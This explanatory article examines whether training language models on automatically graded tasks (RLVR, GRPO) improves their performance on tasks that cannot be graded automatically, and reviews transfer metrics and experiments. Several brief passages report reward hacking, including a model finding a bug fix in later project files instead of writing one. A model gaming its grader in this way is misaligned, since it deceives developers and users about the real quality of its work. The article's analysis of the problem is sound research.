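# Do skills trained on automatically graded tasks carry over to tasks that cannot be graded automatically?

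## How does training on automatically graded tasks work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or coding task several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. AI companies have used RLVR heavily since late 2024 to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

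An automatically graded task is one that a program can score quickly and reliably. A lot of valuable work can't be scored this way, such as writing a legal opinion or choosing which research project to start next. A task is unverified if training has no cheap, reliable grader for it, though the difference is a matter of degree. If training on automatically graded tasks also makes a model better at unverified ones, that improvement is called transfer.

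### The stages of training

RLVR usually comes near the end of a model's training, and the model already has most of its abilities by then. In pre-training, developers gather enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network's weights (the numbers inside it) so that it predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the next token. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about how proofs go and how lawyers argue, because people write both down. Work at the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much pre-training can contribute. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a small model that solved 12.5% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and continued its pre-training on 500 billion tokens, over half of them from mathematical web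 pages. The model then solved 36.2%, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer instead. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce those responses. This is still next-token prediction, but the model learns from chosen text, and that choice limits what it can learn. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper behind DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, argues that a model that imitates human reasoning can get no better than the examples.

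In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating an example, something scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network called a reward model. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and from many thousands of these choices the reward model learns to give any response a number. Sometimes another model makes the comparisons instead of people. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek had another of its own models compare each pair four times, and kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores clearly differed.

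RLVR keeps this arrangement and changes the scorer. In place of the reward model it has a verifier: a program, or sometimes another model, that checks the answer against a reference, a test or a proof rule. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name and described the method in just those terms, as the RLHF objective with a verification function where the reward model used to be. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, set out the two rewards for a prompt x and a response y roughly like this:

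| | RLVR: match with a reference answer | RLHF: reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r(x, y) | 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference answer a(x), otherwise 0 | the number that the reward model gives to the whole response y |
| What it requires | a reference answer for every prompt | a large set of preferences, collected once; no reference answers |
| Where it applies | only where a program can check the answer | any subject the reward model covers, including open-ended conversation |

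When a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, the verifier only has to check that the response ends with 47. If the question is whether to accept a job in another city, there is no reference answer to check against. A reward model will still score the response, but the score is a prediction of what people would prefer, and a model in training can learn to produce responses that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek gave it as a reason for not using a learned reward model on reasoning tasks.

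### One training step, with numbers

Suppose the divisibility question is a training problem, and the developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that Shao and colleagues introduced. The model writes eight separate answers, which differ because sampling involves chance. Two reach the correct result, 47. The other six are wrong, and several of them give 53 because they count the multiples of 15 twice. The verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.

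GRPO then works out an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. So each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training then changes the weights to raise the probability of every token in the two correct answers and, less strongly, to lower the probability of every token in the six wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes the model as becoming "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others."

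Developers limit how much one training step can change the model. In *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, the formula stops changing a token's probability further once it has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%. Many versions of this training also penalise the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. After each step, the model answers the next batch of problems and the cycle repeats.

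Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Because the verifier checks only the final number, an answer that reaches the right number by luck despite mistakes is reinforced as strongly as one with no mistakes. If an answer's only mistake is in its last line, training still makes every token in it less probable. This should partly even out over many problems, since sound working reaches the right number more often than luck does.

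How hard the problem is for the model matters a good deal. When rewards are 0 or 1, which is how *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes GRPO, the advantages depend only on the share of correct answers:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
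| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight answers to a problem get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that problem because there is nothing to compare. Developers therefore need RLVR tasks that the model can already do occasionally. Barber and Denain, in an article for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed on a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Large groups help because a model with a 2% chance of success will fail all of eight attempts about 85% of the time, but all of 64 attempts only about 27% of the time.

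GRPO and RLVR are separate ideas, although people often mention them together. GRPO turns scores into updates and can use scores from any source; Shao and colleagues themselves used it with a learned reward model. Training is RLVR when a verifier supplies the reward, and it can use other algorithms. Lambert and colleagues ran it with PPO, an older algorithm that trains an extra network to estimate the expected score.

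### Why mathematics and code came first

Mathematics and programming already had ways to check answers automatically. Math competition problems have published answers, often a single number, which a program can compare with the model's answer using very little computation. Programmers were writing tests for their code long before those tests were used to train language models. Mathematics also doesn't require a simulated workplace, since the model can work entirely in text.

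OpenAI's o1, which the company announced in September 2024, showed how large the gains from this training could be. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported results on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%, and accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning. The gains seemed uneven, though. In the same announcement, people who compared anonymous responses from GPT-4o and a preview version of o1 preferred the new model by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks.

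OpenAI published few details of its training. Two months later, Lambert and colleagues released full details of their own, smaller training run. They used about 30,000 prompts: school word problems, MATH problems, and instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum length. In their model with 8 billion weights, this last stage of training raised the score on the word problems from 84.3% to 87.6% and on MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%. The average over all their tests, most of which measured skills outside the RLVR data, rose from 64.4 to 64.8. So the model improved mostly on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, though the run was short and the model had already been through SFT and preference training.

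*DeepSeek-R1* reported a much larger experiment in January 2025. DeepSeek skipped SFT and trained a base model with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic. The reward had two parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the working inside the required tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of over five million graded answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model began checking its work and trying other approaches, though no one had shown it examples of either.

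DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek attributed the last weakness to the narrow range of training tasks. That is plausible, but R1-Zero had also skipped the SFT stage, where models usually learn to write for a reader, so this result alone does not show that reasoning skill fails to carry over.

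By the end of 2025 the method was standard. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### From answer keys to simulated workplaces

Most of these early tasks ended after a single response. In 2025, Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* still described the usual reward as being for a single interaction, such as one coding task, one mathematical answer or one search. Since then, developers have put much of their effort into agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers train agents in an environment, which Barber and Denain define as the set of actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects. One of their examples is a copy of Excel in which the model must build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grader compares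 the result with a reference solution.

Models now train on a wide range of automatically graded tasks. *GLM-5* describes training on more than 10,000 real software-engineering and terminal tasks, along with multi-step searches. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds simulated services from more than 150 domains, with random tool names so that the model cannot rely on memory. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) uses one training framework for three different kinds of task: fixing a reported bug using only a command line, searching the web, and carrying out everyday errands such as placing an order or moving money between accounts. The bug fixes are graded with the project's tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that one of the company's clusters manages hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once.

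A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's sources, who named office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as a major area of growth. Much of the effort in building tasks goes into preventing reward hacking, since verifiers are also vulnerable to it. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may instead find the fix in a later version of the project's files.

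Even a sound grader checks only part of what makes a solution good. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests and earn the same reward, even though some are better engineered than others.

### Where other abilities could come from

In RLVR, a task without an automatic grader produces no reward, so it doesn't update the model. If a model still gets better at such a task, like advising a client, the improvement must come from something other than RLVR on that task. It could be transfer from graded tasks. For example, a model that learned to check its work on algebra might also catch a mistake in a memo. The improvement could also come from pre-training on more or better text, or the developers may have trained the model directly on the task with another reward, such as a reward model's score or a model's grade against a written list of criteria.

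Opinions differ on how much transfer to expect. Kyars argues in *What is RLVR?* that the more verifiable a task is, the more training can improve performance on it, and considers writing extremely unverifiable. One founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other capabilities. By contrast, OpenAI said that its research agent Deep Research, which it trained on browsing and tool-use tasks, builds on o1's reasoning to take on problems from work and everyday life. Interconnects interpreted this as training on parts of a long job and using prompting to combine them. If that interpretation is right, Deep Research depended on transfer from short tasks to long ones.

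Finished models are poor evidence of whether skills carry over, because their developers combine automatic grading with other kinds of training. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built R1 by adding SFT on writing and other non-reasoning data, and then a round of reinforcement learning that included reward models. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *GLM-5* likewise describes a separate stage for writing, translation and role-play, with a mixture of rules and learned graders. Comparing an RLVR model with an RLHF model is also inconclusive because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the two usually differ in both prompts and reward, and either could explain a gap between them.

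Whether models are worse at unverified tasks is a separate question from whether they improve more slowly at them, and from whether any improvement comes from transfer or direct training. For example, R1 was better than R1-Zero at writing, an unverified task, but DeepSeek had trained R1 directly on writing, so the improvement is not evidence of transfer.

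## What makes a task hard to check, and how would transfer to it be measured?

Advising a client and writing a short story both cannot be graded automatically, but for different reasons. The client may know within a year whether the advice was good, but readers may never agree about the story. The reason matters for training because developers can get around some obstacles to grading more easily than others. It also matters for measuring transfer, because any claim that a model has improved at such a task depends on scoring its work somehow.

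### Verifier's law

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that the gap varies a lot from task to task. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

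Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei gives no units for either quantity, so "proportional" is best read loosely. Verifiability depends on five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the grader can check many solutions at the same time.
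4. Low noise: the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Reinforcement learning needs so many graded attempts that the speed of checking matters. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), an automatic check costs fractions of a cent and takes milliseconds. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the five million answers in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would need more than 400 working years.

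Noise can be a problem even with an automatic grader. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes tasks on which all four attempts failed because the verifier was broken. Most often, the reference solution and the verifier made the same mistake in deriving the answer, so the verifier rejected every correct answer. The developers now trust a very hard task only after independently checking the expected answer by substituting it into the original problem.

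Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for models) are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because researchers rarely build benchmarks from tasks they can't grade. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, tells readers to reject any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. With so few benchmarks for tasks that are hard to grade, the record of solved benchmarks can't show that AI progressed more slowly on those tasks.

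The law also covers only direct training. It doesn't predict how much a model will improve at tasks it never trained on, so it could be true even if transfer were large. Karpathy argues that progress on unverifiable tasks has to come from generalisation or from weaker methods such as imitation. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI is improving quickly at many of these tasks too.

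### Why some tasks are hard to check

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. A senior lawyer can tell whether a contract is sound, but no developer will pay for that opinion millions of times. Developers can train a model to imitate the lawyer's verdicts, which is much cheaper but adds noise. They can also do the expensive work in advance. Wei notes that each check costs very little once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

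Other tasks are slow to check. Nobody can score a forecast of next year's sales today, but scoring it will be easy once the year is over. Developers can avoid some of the wait by training a model on old questions with known outcomes, provided that its pre-training data didn't include those outcomes.

Spending more money or time on checking doesn't help much when people disagree about what is good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally distinguishes such tasks from those whose answers can be settled. A task is "fully verifiable" if the question X leaves no uncertainty about the answer Y, written H(Y|X) = 0. It is "ideally verifiable" if some further information would settle the answer, as next year's accounts would settle the sales forecast. On an unverifiable task, people would still disagree even if they had all the information, and their disagreement adds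 noise to the reward. These definitions cover only whether an answer is fixed, so even a fully verifiable task can be impractical to check. The opening position in chess has a definite result under perfect play, but working it out could take more computation than anyone has.

A task can be hard to check because its goal is unclear. *Benchmarking real work* calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to tell whether someone has achieved it, and argues that existing tests of AI include too few such tasks. *Good Benchmarks* suggests a rough test of whether a goal is clear enough. If two experts each wrote a grader from the task description, any solution that passed one grader should pass the other. A task like "Make our meetings more useful" would fail this test.

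*Can we safely automate alignment research*, which discusses research on making AI systems behave as people intend, compares how hard different kinds of research are to evaluate. Work that aims to raise a numerical score is the easiest. Ordinary experimental science is harder, though people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual research is harder still, because people can do little to evaluate it except think about it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that some tasks are unsafe to verify. The surest way to learn whether a safety measure can contain a dangerous AI system may be to depend on it, which is too dangerous when the measure might fail.

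A single piece of work usually contains some claims that are harder to check than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how models respond when users push wrong answers or opinions, treats the difficulty of checking as a property of each claim. In a logic puzzle about pet owners, one clue may be enough to refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, while refuting another claim may require combining several clues. Similarly, a program could check a strategy memo's sales figures against the company's accounts, but it could not check the memo's advice to leave the German market.

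### A proof, a strategy memo and a short story

These three tasks fall short of Wei's ideal in different ways:

| | Mathematical proof | Strategy memo | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes: the argument is valid or it isn't | Partly: the company can see what happened, but not what another strategy would have achieved | No: good readers disagree |
| Speed | Often seconds if the proof is in a formal language; hours or longer for a person reading ordinary prose | Months or years | Minutes per reader |
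| Scale | High for formal proofs; otherwise limited by the supply of experts | Very low: a company can follow only one strategy at a time | Moderate: many readers can work at once, but they cost money |
| Low noise | Yes for formal proofs; human and model readers miss gaps | No: luck and execution affect the outcome | No for one reader; an average is steadier but measures popularity |
| Continuous reward | Not for validity, though readers can rank proofs by clarity | Partly: profits or the accuracy of predictions | Yes: readers can say which of two stories they prefer |

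Whether a proof can be graded automatically depends on the language it is written in. Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof in a formal language, but a person or a model has to judge a proof in ordinary English. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) argues that a single model acting as judge struggles most with long, open-ended reasoning of this kind.

The memo is hard to grade mainly because its results take time to appear and depend partly on luck. A company could collect hundreds of old memos, see what happened after each one, and train a model on the results, though bad luck would sometimes give good advice a bad score. Waiting wouldn't make the story easier to grade. Yet the story does better than the proof on continuous reward, because readers can rank stories even when they can't say what makes one good, and RLHF depends on comparisons like these.

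Evidence about one of these tasks may therefore not apply to the others. Practice at finding gaps in a mathematical argument could plausibly help a model find gaps in a memo, but it seems less likely to help the model write a better ending to a story.

### New subjects and missing graders

Transfer to a different subject is not the same as transfer to a task without a grader. Suppose a developer trains a model only on competition mathematics. Four tests would then measure different things:

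| | A program can grade it | No reliable automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solving new competition problems | Judging which of two proofs is clearer |
| Another subject | Answering multiple-choice questions in chemistry | Advising a client in a contract dispute |

Better answers to chemistry questions with an answer key would show transfer to a new subject, but those questions are as checkable as the training problems. Better judgements about the clarity of proofs would show transfer to a less checkable task within the same subject. If the model got no better at advising the client, either the change of subject or the lack of a grader could explain it. The chemistry and proof tests help to separate these explanations because each changes only one of the two factors.

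Researchers can measure progress on tasks that cannot be graded automatically because testing requires far fewer grades than training. They may be able to pay experts to mark 300 memos, but not five million.

### Three ways to put a number on transfer

The Transferability Index comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* It compares a model's average gain in one group of tests with its average gain in mathematics. The average gain in a group g is

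ΔR_g = (1 ÷ |B_g|) × Σ [(R_b^model − R_b^base) ÷ R_b^base]

Here B_g is the set of tests in the group and |B_g| is the number of tests in it. R_b^base is the score on test b before the training, and R_b^model is the score afterwards. The sign Σ means that the gains from all the tests in the group are added together. Each gain is relative to the starting score, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as a gain of 50%. The index is then

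TI_g = (ΔR_g ÷ ΔR_math) × 100

where ΔR_math is the average gain on mathematics tests. An index of 100 means that the model improved as much, in relative terms, on the other tests as it did in mathematics. If mathematics scores rose, an index below zero means that the model got worse on the other tests on average.

In one experiment, Huan and colleagues used GRPO to train an open model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems only. The model's average relative gain was 176% in mathematics and 52% on four tests that need little reasoning, which gives an index of 29.3. The index would be about 4.6 without CoQA, a test in which the model answers questions about a passage over the course of a conversation. The model's CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%, while its relative gains on the other three tests were between 1% and 14%.

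The index is also unstable when the mathematics gain is small. Another model in the same study has an index of 741.5 for reasoning outside mathematics, although it got worse on two of the four tests in that group. Its mathematics scores rose by only 18% on average, while its score on a planning test, ACPBench, rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The index is therefore best read alongside the separate test scores. A program can also score the answers to the tests in every group, so the index as Huan and colleagues used it measures transfer across subjects rather than to tasks that are hard to check.

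The spillover ratio applies the same idea to checkability:

spillover ratio = relative gain on unverified tasks ÷ relative gain on automatically graded tasks

If training raises scores on graded tasks by 50% and experts' marks for strategy memos by 5%, the spillover ratio is 10%. This ratio has a weakness, because relative gains depend on where the marking scale begins. If a story's average mark rises from 5 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 10, the gain is 20%. On a scale of 0 to 9, the same judgments would raise the mark from 4 to 5, a gain of 25%.

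The sample multiplier compares amounts of training instead of gains:

sample multiplier = off-target examples needed ÷ direct examples needed, for the same improvement on the target task

For example, a model might learn to judge the clarity of proofs from 1,000 pairs of proofs that mathematicians have compared. If it would need 5,000 competition problems to reach the same level of skill, the multiplier is 5. Measuring the multiplier requires training on the target task, so somebody must grade at least a small set of examples. If training on competition problems stops improving the model before it reaches that level, the multiplier is infinite.

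### Two guesses that are hard to compare

In December 2025 Gavin Leech wrote in *AI in 2025*, his review of the year's progress, that generalisation from tasks with a verifier to tasks without one "remains unclear even after two years of trying." A reader strongly disagreed, pointing to Claude Opus 4.5, then a new Anthropic model, which could explain a paper and propose follow-up experiments. The reader doubted that a model with only pre-training could do as well. Leech accepted that reinforcement learning had made models more useful. To make the disagreement testable, he suggested a ratio of gains, and he guessed that the spillover to unverified tasks was below 10%.

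The reader replied with a guess that the sample multiplier is most likely between 3 and 10 for closely related tasks. The reader's example was training on more olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. Neither of them offered a measurement.

Leech's guess and the reader's could both be correct, even though Leech seems to expect little transfer and the reader a lot. Suppose that training on 1,000 graded problems raises graded scores by 50% and the marks for strategy memos by 2.5%. The spillover ratio is then 5%, which is within Leech's range. Suppose also that training directly on 1,000 marked memos raises memo marks by only 10%. If gains grow in proportion to the amount of training, it would take 4,000 graded problems to produce the same 10% gain, so the multiplier is 4, which is within the reader's range. Memos in this example are hard to improve by any kind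 of training. This lowers the spillover ratio, because that ratio compares memos with graded tasks, but it doesn't raise the multiplier, which compares two ways of improving at memos.

Converting one number into the other would also require knowing how quickly returns diminish. If gains grew with the square root of the amount of training, the model in this example would need 16,000 graded problems to match the 1,000 memos, a multiplier of 16. The reader acknowledged that diminishing returns mean the multiplier isn't constant. Leech's guess was also about unverified tasks in general, while the reader's was about tasks closely related to the training tasks.

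### What can distort the measurements

A model may score badly because it puts its answers in the wrong form, as base models often do. Almost any training that teaches it to finish with a clear answer will then raise its scores on many tests, without making it better at the underlying tasks. This may explain part of the CoQA result. Before training, the model correctly answered only one in ten questions about a passage, which is a little surprising given that it scored 67.7% on a test of common sense about time. Researchers can test for this by training a second copy of the model on answer formats alone and comparing the two.

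Undisclosed training data is harder to deal with. Leech said in the same exchange that he didn't know which tasks the companies trained on, so he didn't know which tasks belonged on the graded side of the ratio. Another reader suggested Claude's progress at Pokémon as an example of transfer. Leech assumed that developers optimise for any much-discussed benchmark, and accepted the example only after the reader quoted a notice on the game's live stream that Claude had never trained on Pokémon. But a program can track progress through the game, so this would be transfer to a new subject, not to an unverified task.

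Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model checking solutions to well-known problems may remember the correct solution instead of checking each step. Leech guessed, with low confidence, that real general improvement accounted for a quarter of the apparent progress in 2025. He attributed the rest in equal parts to hidden contamination, training aimed at particular benchmarks, and reinforcement learning on narrow tasks.

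A person or another model usually scores answers to tasks that cannot be graded automatically, and these judges have preferences. If a judge favours long answers, a model whose responses grew longer in training, as R1-Zero's did, could seem to give better advice when it only writes more. Having a model grade its own answers is also risky, because it may miss the same errors it made when writing them. Researchers can reduce these problems by using several judges and comparing answers of similar length.

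Scores near the top of a test can make transfer look larger than it is. *AI in 2025* already described competition mathematics as solved. A model that goes from 96% to 98% on a graded test halves its errors, but its relative gain is only about 2%. If its memo marks rise from 50 to 51, that is also a 2% gain, so the spillover ratio would be close to 100%.

Pass-or-fail grading can hide transfer when models still perform poorly on a task. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over three years, on reproducing the same piece of research. Finer measurement showed steady progress years before the ability seemed to appear. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a pass-or-fail check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable.

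## Does training in one automatically graded subject help in another?

Transfer is easiest to measure when the training subject and the test subject both have answer keys. In most of these experiments, training on mathematics, code or science also raises scores in the other two. Scores in subjects less similar to the training problems rise much less, and some fall. Results vary a lot between studies, partly because training often changes the form of a model's answers as well as its reasoning.

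### Released models and their starting points

Many developers publish a reasoning model along with the model they started from, which lets other researchers compare the two. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 18 open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. They chose models whose developers had disclosed the reinforcement learning data, and ran each pair on 16 tests. The tests covered mathematics, code and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes questions about law, medicine and finance. The models improved by an average of 2.9 percentage points on the subjects in their training data, but got 3.2 points worse on other subjects.

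Those averages are a poor guide to what a typical model would do, because the results varied widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse even at the subjects they had trained on. Three lost more than 20 points on other subjects, and without them the average on those subjects would be a gain of 1.3 points. The Absolute Zero coder model came in three sizes. Outside code, the smallest gained 2.6 points, the middle one lost 23.3 and the largest gained 24.3.

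Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, while models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Scores on the knowledge questions barely changed for models trained on either subject or both, falling by 0.3 points on average.

Developers use different data and settings, so Hu and colleagues also trained three models of their own under the same conditions. All three started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from R1, and each trained on 40,000 problems from one of the three groups. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else. Its code scores rose, so the loss came from the knowledge questions. The code model also got worse on knowledge questions.

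The third model makes these losses harder to interpret. Trained on general questions outside mathematics and code, it improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests. If even training on general questions doesn't help with law and medicine, then the fact that mathematics training doesn't help either isn't strong evidence against transfer. A small model may lack the facts these tests require, and rewarding correct final answers is a slow way to teach facts.

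### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divided graded problems more finely. Its dataset, Guru, has six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. The researchers trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from a different subject, and then repeated the experiment with the 32-billion-weight version. Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, appear in most of this research.

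Mathematics, code and science scores generally rose even when the model had trained on a different subject. Logic, simulation and table scores rose very little unless the model had trained on that subject. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the difference. The web contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so a base model may already have abilities in these subjects that almost any reasoning training will bring out. Logic grids are less common on the web, so the model has to learn to solve them during reasoning training.

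That is plausible, but the difficulty of the tests could explain some of the same results. In mathematics, training on other subjects raised scores on the fairly easy MATH problems much more than on the harder AIME. In code, it helped more with short exercises than with contest problems. The tests with the lowest starting scores showed almost no gain, including ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles in the logic group. Logic and simulation may therefore have gained little partly because their tests were hard.

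The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly hard mathematics problems, it scored higher on AIME than when they used a full range (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises (73.1% against 82.3%). A developer who wants the best mathematics model may therefore choose training problems that make it worse at easy tasks in other subjects.

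In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found larger gains between subjects. They wrote programs that generate over 100 kinds of problem and check the answers, then trained copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, each on one category of problem. The model had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The table gives its accuracy before this training and the change in percentage points afterwards. Empty cells are pairs without a reported result.

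| Test category | Before | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | same category | +29.1 | | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5% | +7.2 | same category | +2.9 | |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | +16.6 | +15.6 | | |
| Geometry | 0.8% | | +22.3 | | +6.0 |
| Cognition (recognising patterns) | 11.6% | | | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8% | | | +9.1 | +2.7 |
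| Games | 8.4% | +0.8 | | −0.8 | same category |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5% | −2.3 | | | −2.2 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 reported pairs, but 13 other possible pairs are missing, so the share across all pairs could be quite different. The abstract pattern puzzles gained nothing from training on other categories, as in the Guru experiment. Training on games nearly doubled the model's algebra accuracy, even though it soon stopped improving at the games. It may have learned something more general, such as working step by step or marking its final answer correctly. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, which may have encouraged the latter.

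### One direction may work better than the other

Training in mathematics may help with other subjects more than training in those subjects helps with mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on one of four subjects: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating English questions into SQL database queries. They tested each copy on the other three subjects, which gives 12 pairs of training and test subjects.

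Their results are lower bounds on accuracy instead of ordinary test scores. A test uses a limited sample of problems, so a model's score may be a little higher than its true accuracy. Zhu and colleagues subtract a margin to allow for this:

lower bound = measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

Here m is the number of test problems, n is the number of answers the model gives to each, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a δ of 5%, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points.

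In nine of the 12 pairs, the lower bound was above the model's accuracy before training. Mathematics training helped with all three other subjects, and its largest gain was 25.9 points, in general knowledge. Mathematics was the hardest subject to improve by training on other subjects. The worst result came from training on SQL, which put the lower bound for mathematics 4.0 points below the original model's accuracy. The 2.4-point margin accounts for most of that gap, so the measured loss was probably under 2 points.

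The gain in general knowledge conflicts with *Breaking Barriers*, where mathematics training lowered knowledge scores. The newer model may store more facts that it can use once its reasoning improves. But Zhu and colleagues also cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens and counted a general knowledge answer as correct only if it appeared inside a special box command, as in their mathematics problems. Mathematics training rewards a model for finishing within that limit and boxing its answer, so some of the 25.9-point gain may come from learning to do those two things.

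### When a change of format looks like transfer

Format effects are easiest to see in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained both the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and an "instruct" version that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their main conclusion is that mathematics training helps with puzzles and hurts coding. In the base model, the average puzzle score rose from 9.1% to 24.1% and the average code score fell from 67.5% to 60.6%.

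The results on the separate tests are more complicated. MBPP, like HumanEval, consists of short programming exercises. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out which characters always lie. Zebra puzzles are logic grids.

| Test | Base: before | Base: after mathematics | Instruct: before | Instruct: after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH problems | 56.4% | 76.0% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.1% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 78.1% |
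| MBPP (code) | 64.8% | 39.2% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| Knights and Knaves | 17.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 29.7% |

The base model's code average fell because its MBPP score dropped 26 points while its HumanEval score rose only 12. A model that had become worse at programming would probably have done worse on both. Li and colleagues included three worked examples in the MBPP prompt and none in the HumanEval prompt, so the model may have lost some of its ability to follow examples. The instruct model got worse on both tests, which is better evidence of a real loss in coding ability.

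Most of the base model's puzzle gain came from the Zebra puzzles, and that gain probably reflects better-formatted answers. Training on code raised the base model's Zebra score to 31.2%, more than training on mathematics did. The instruct model, which could already format its answers, started at 31.5% and hardly changed after either kind of training. The Knights and Knaves results are more convincing evidence that training on mathematics helps with puzzles, because both models improved.

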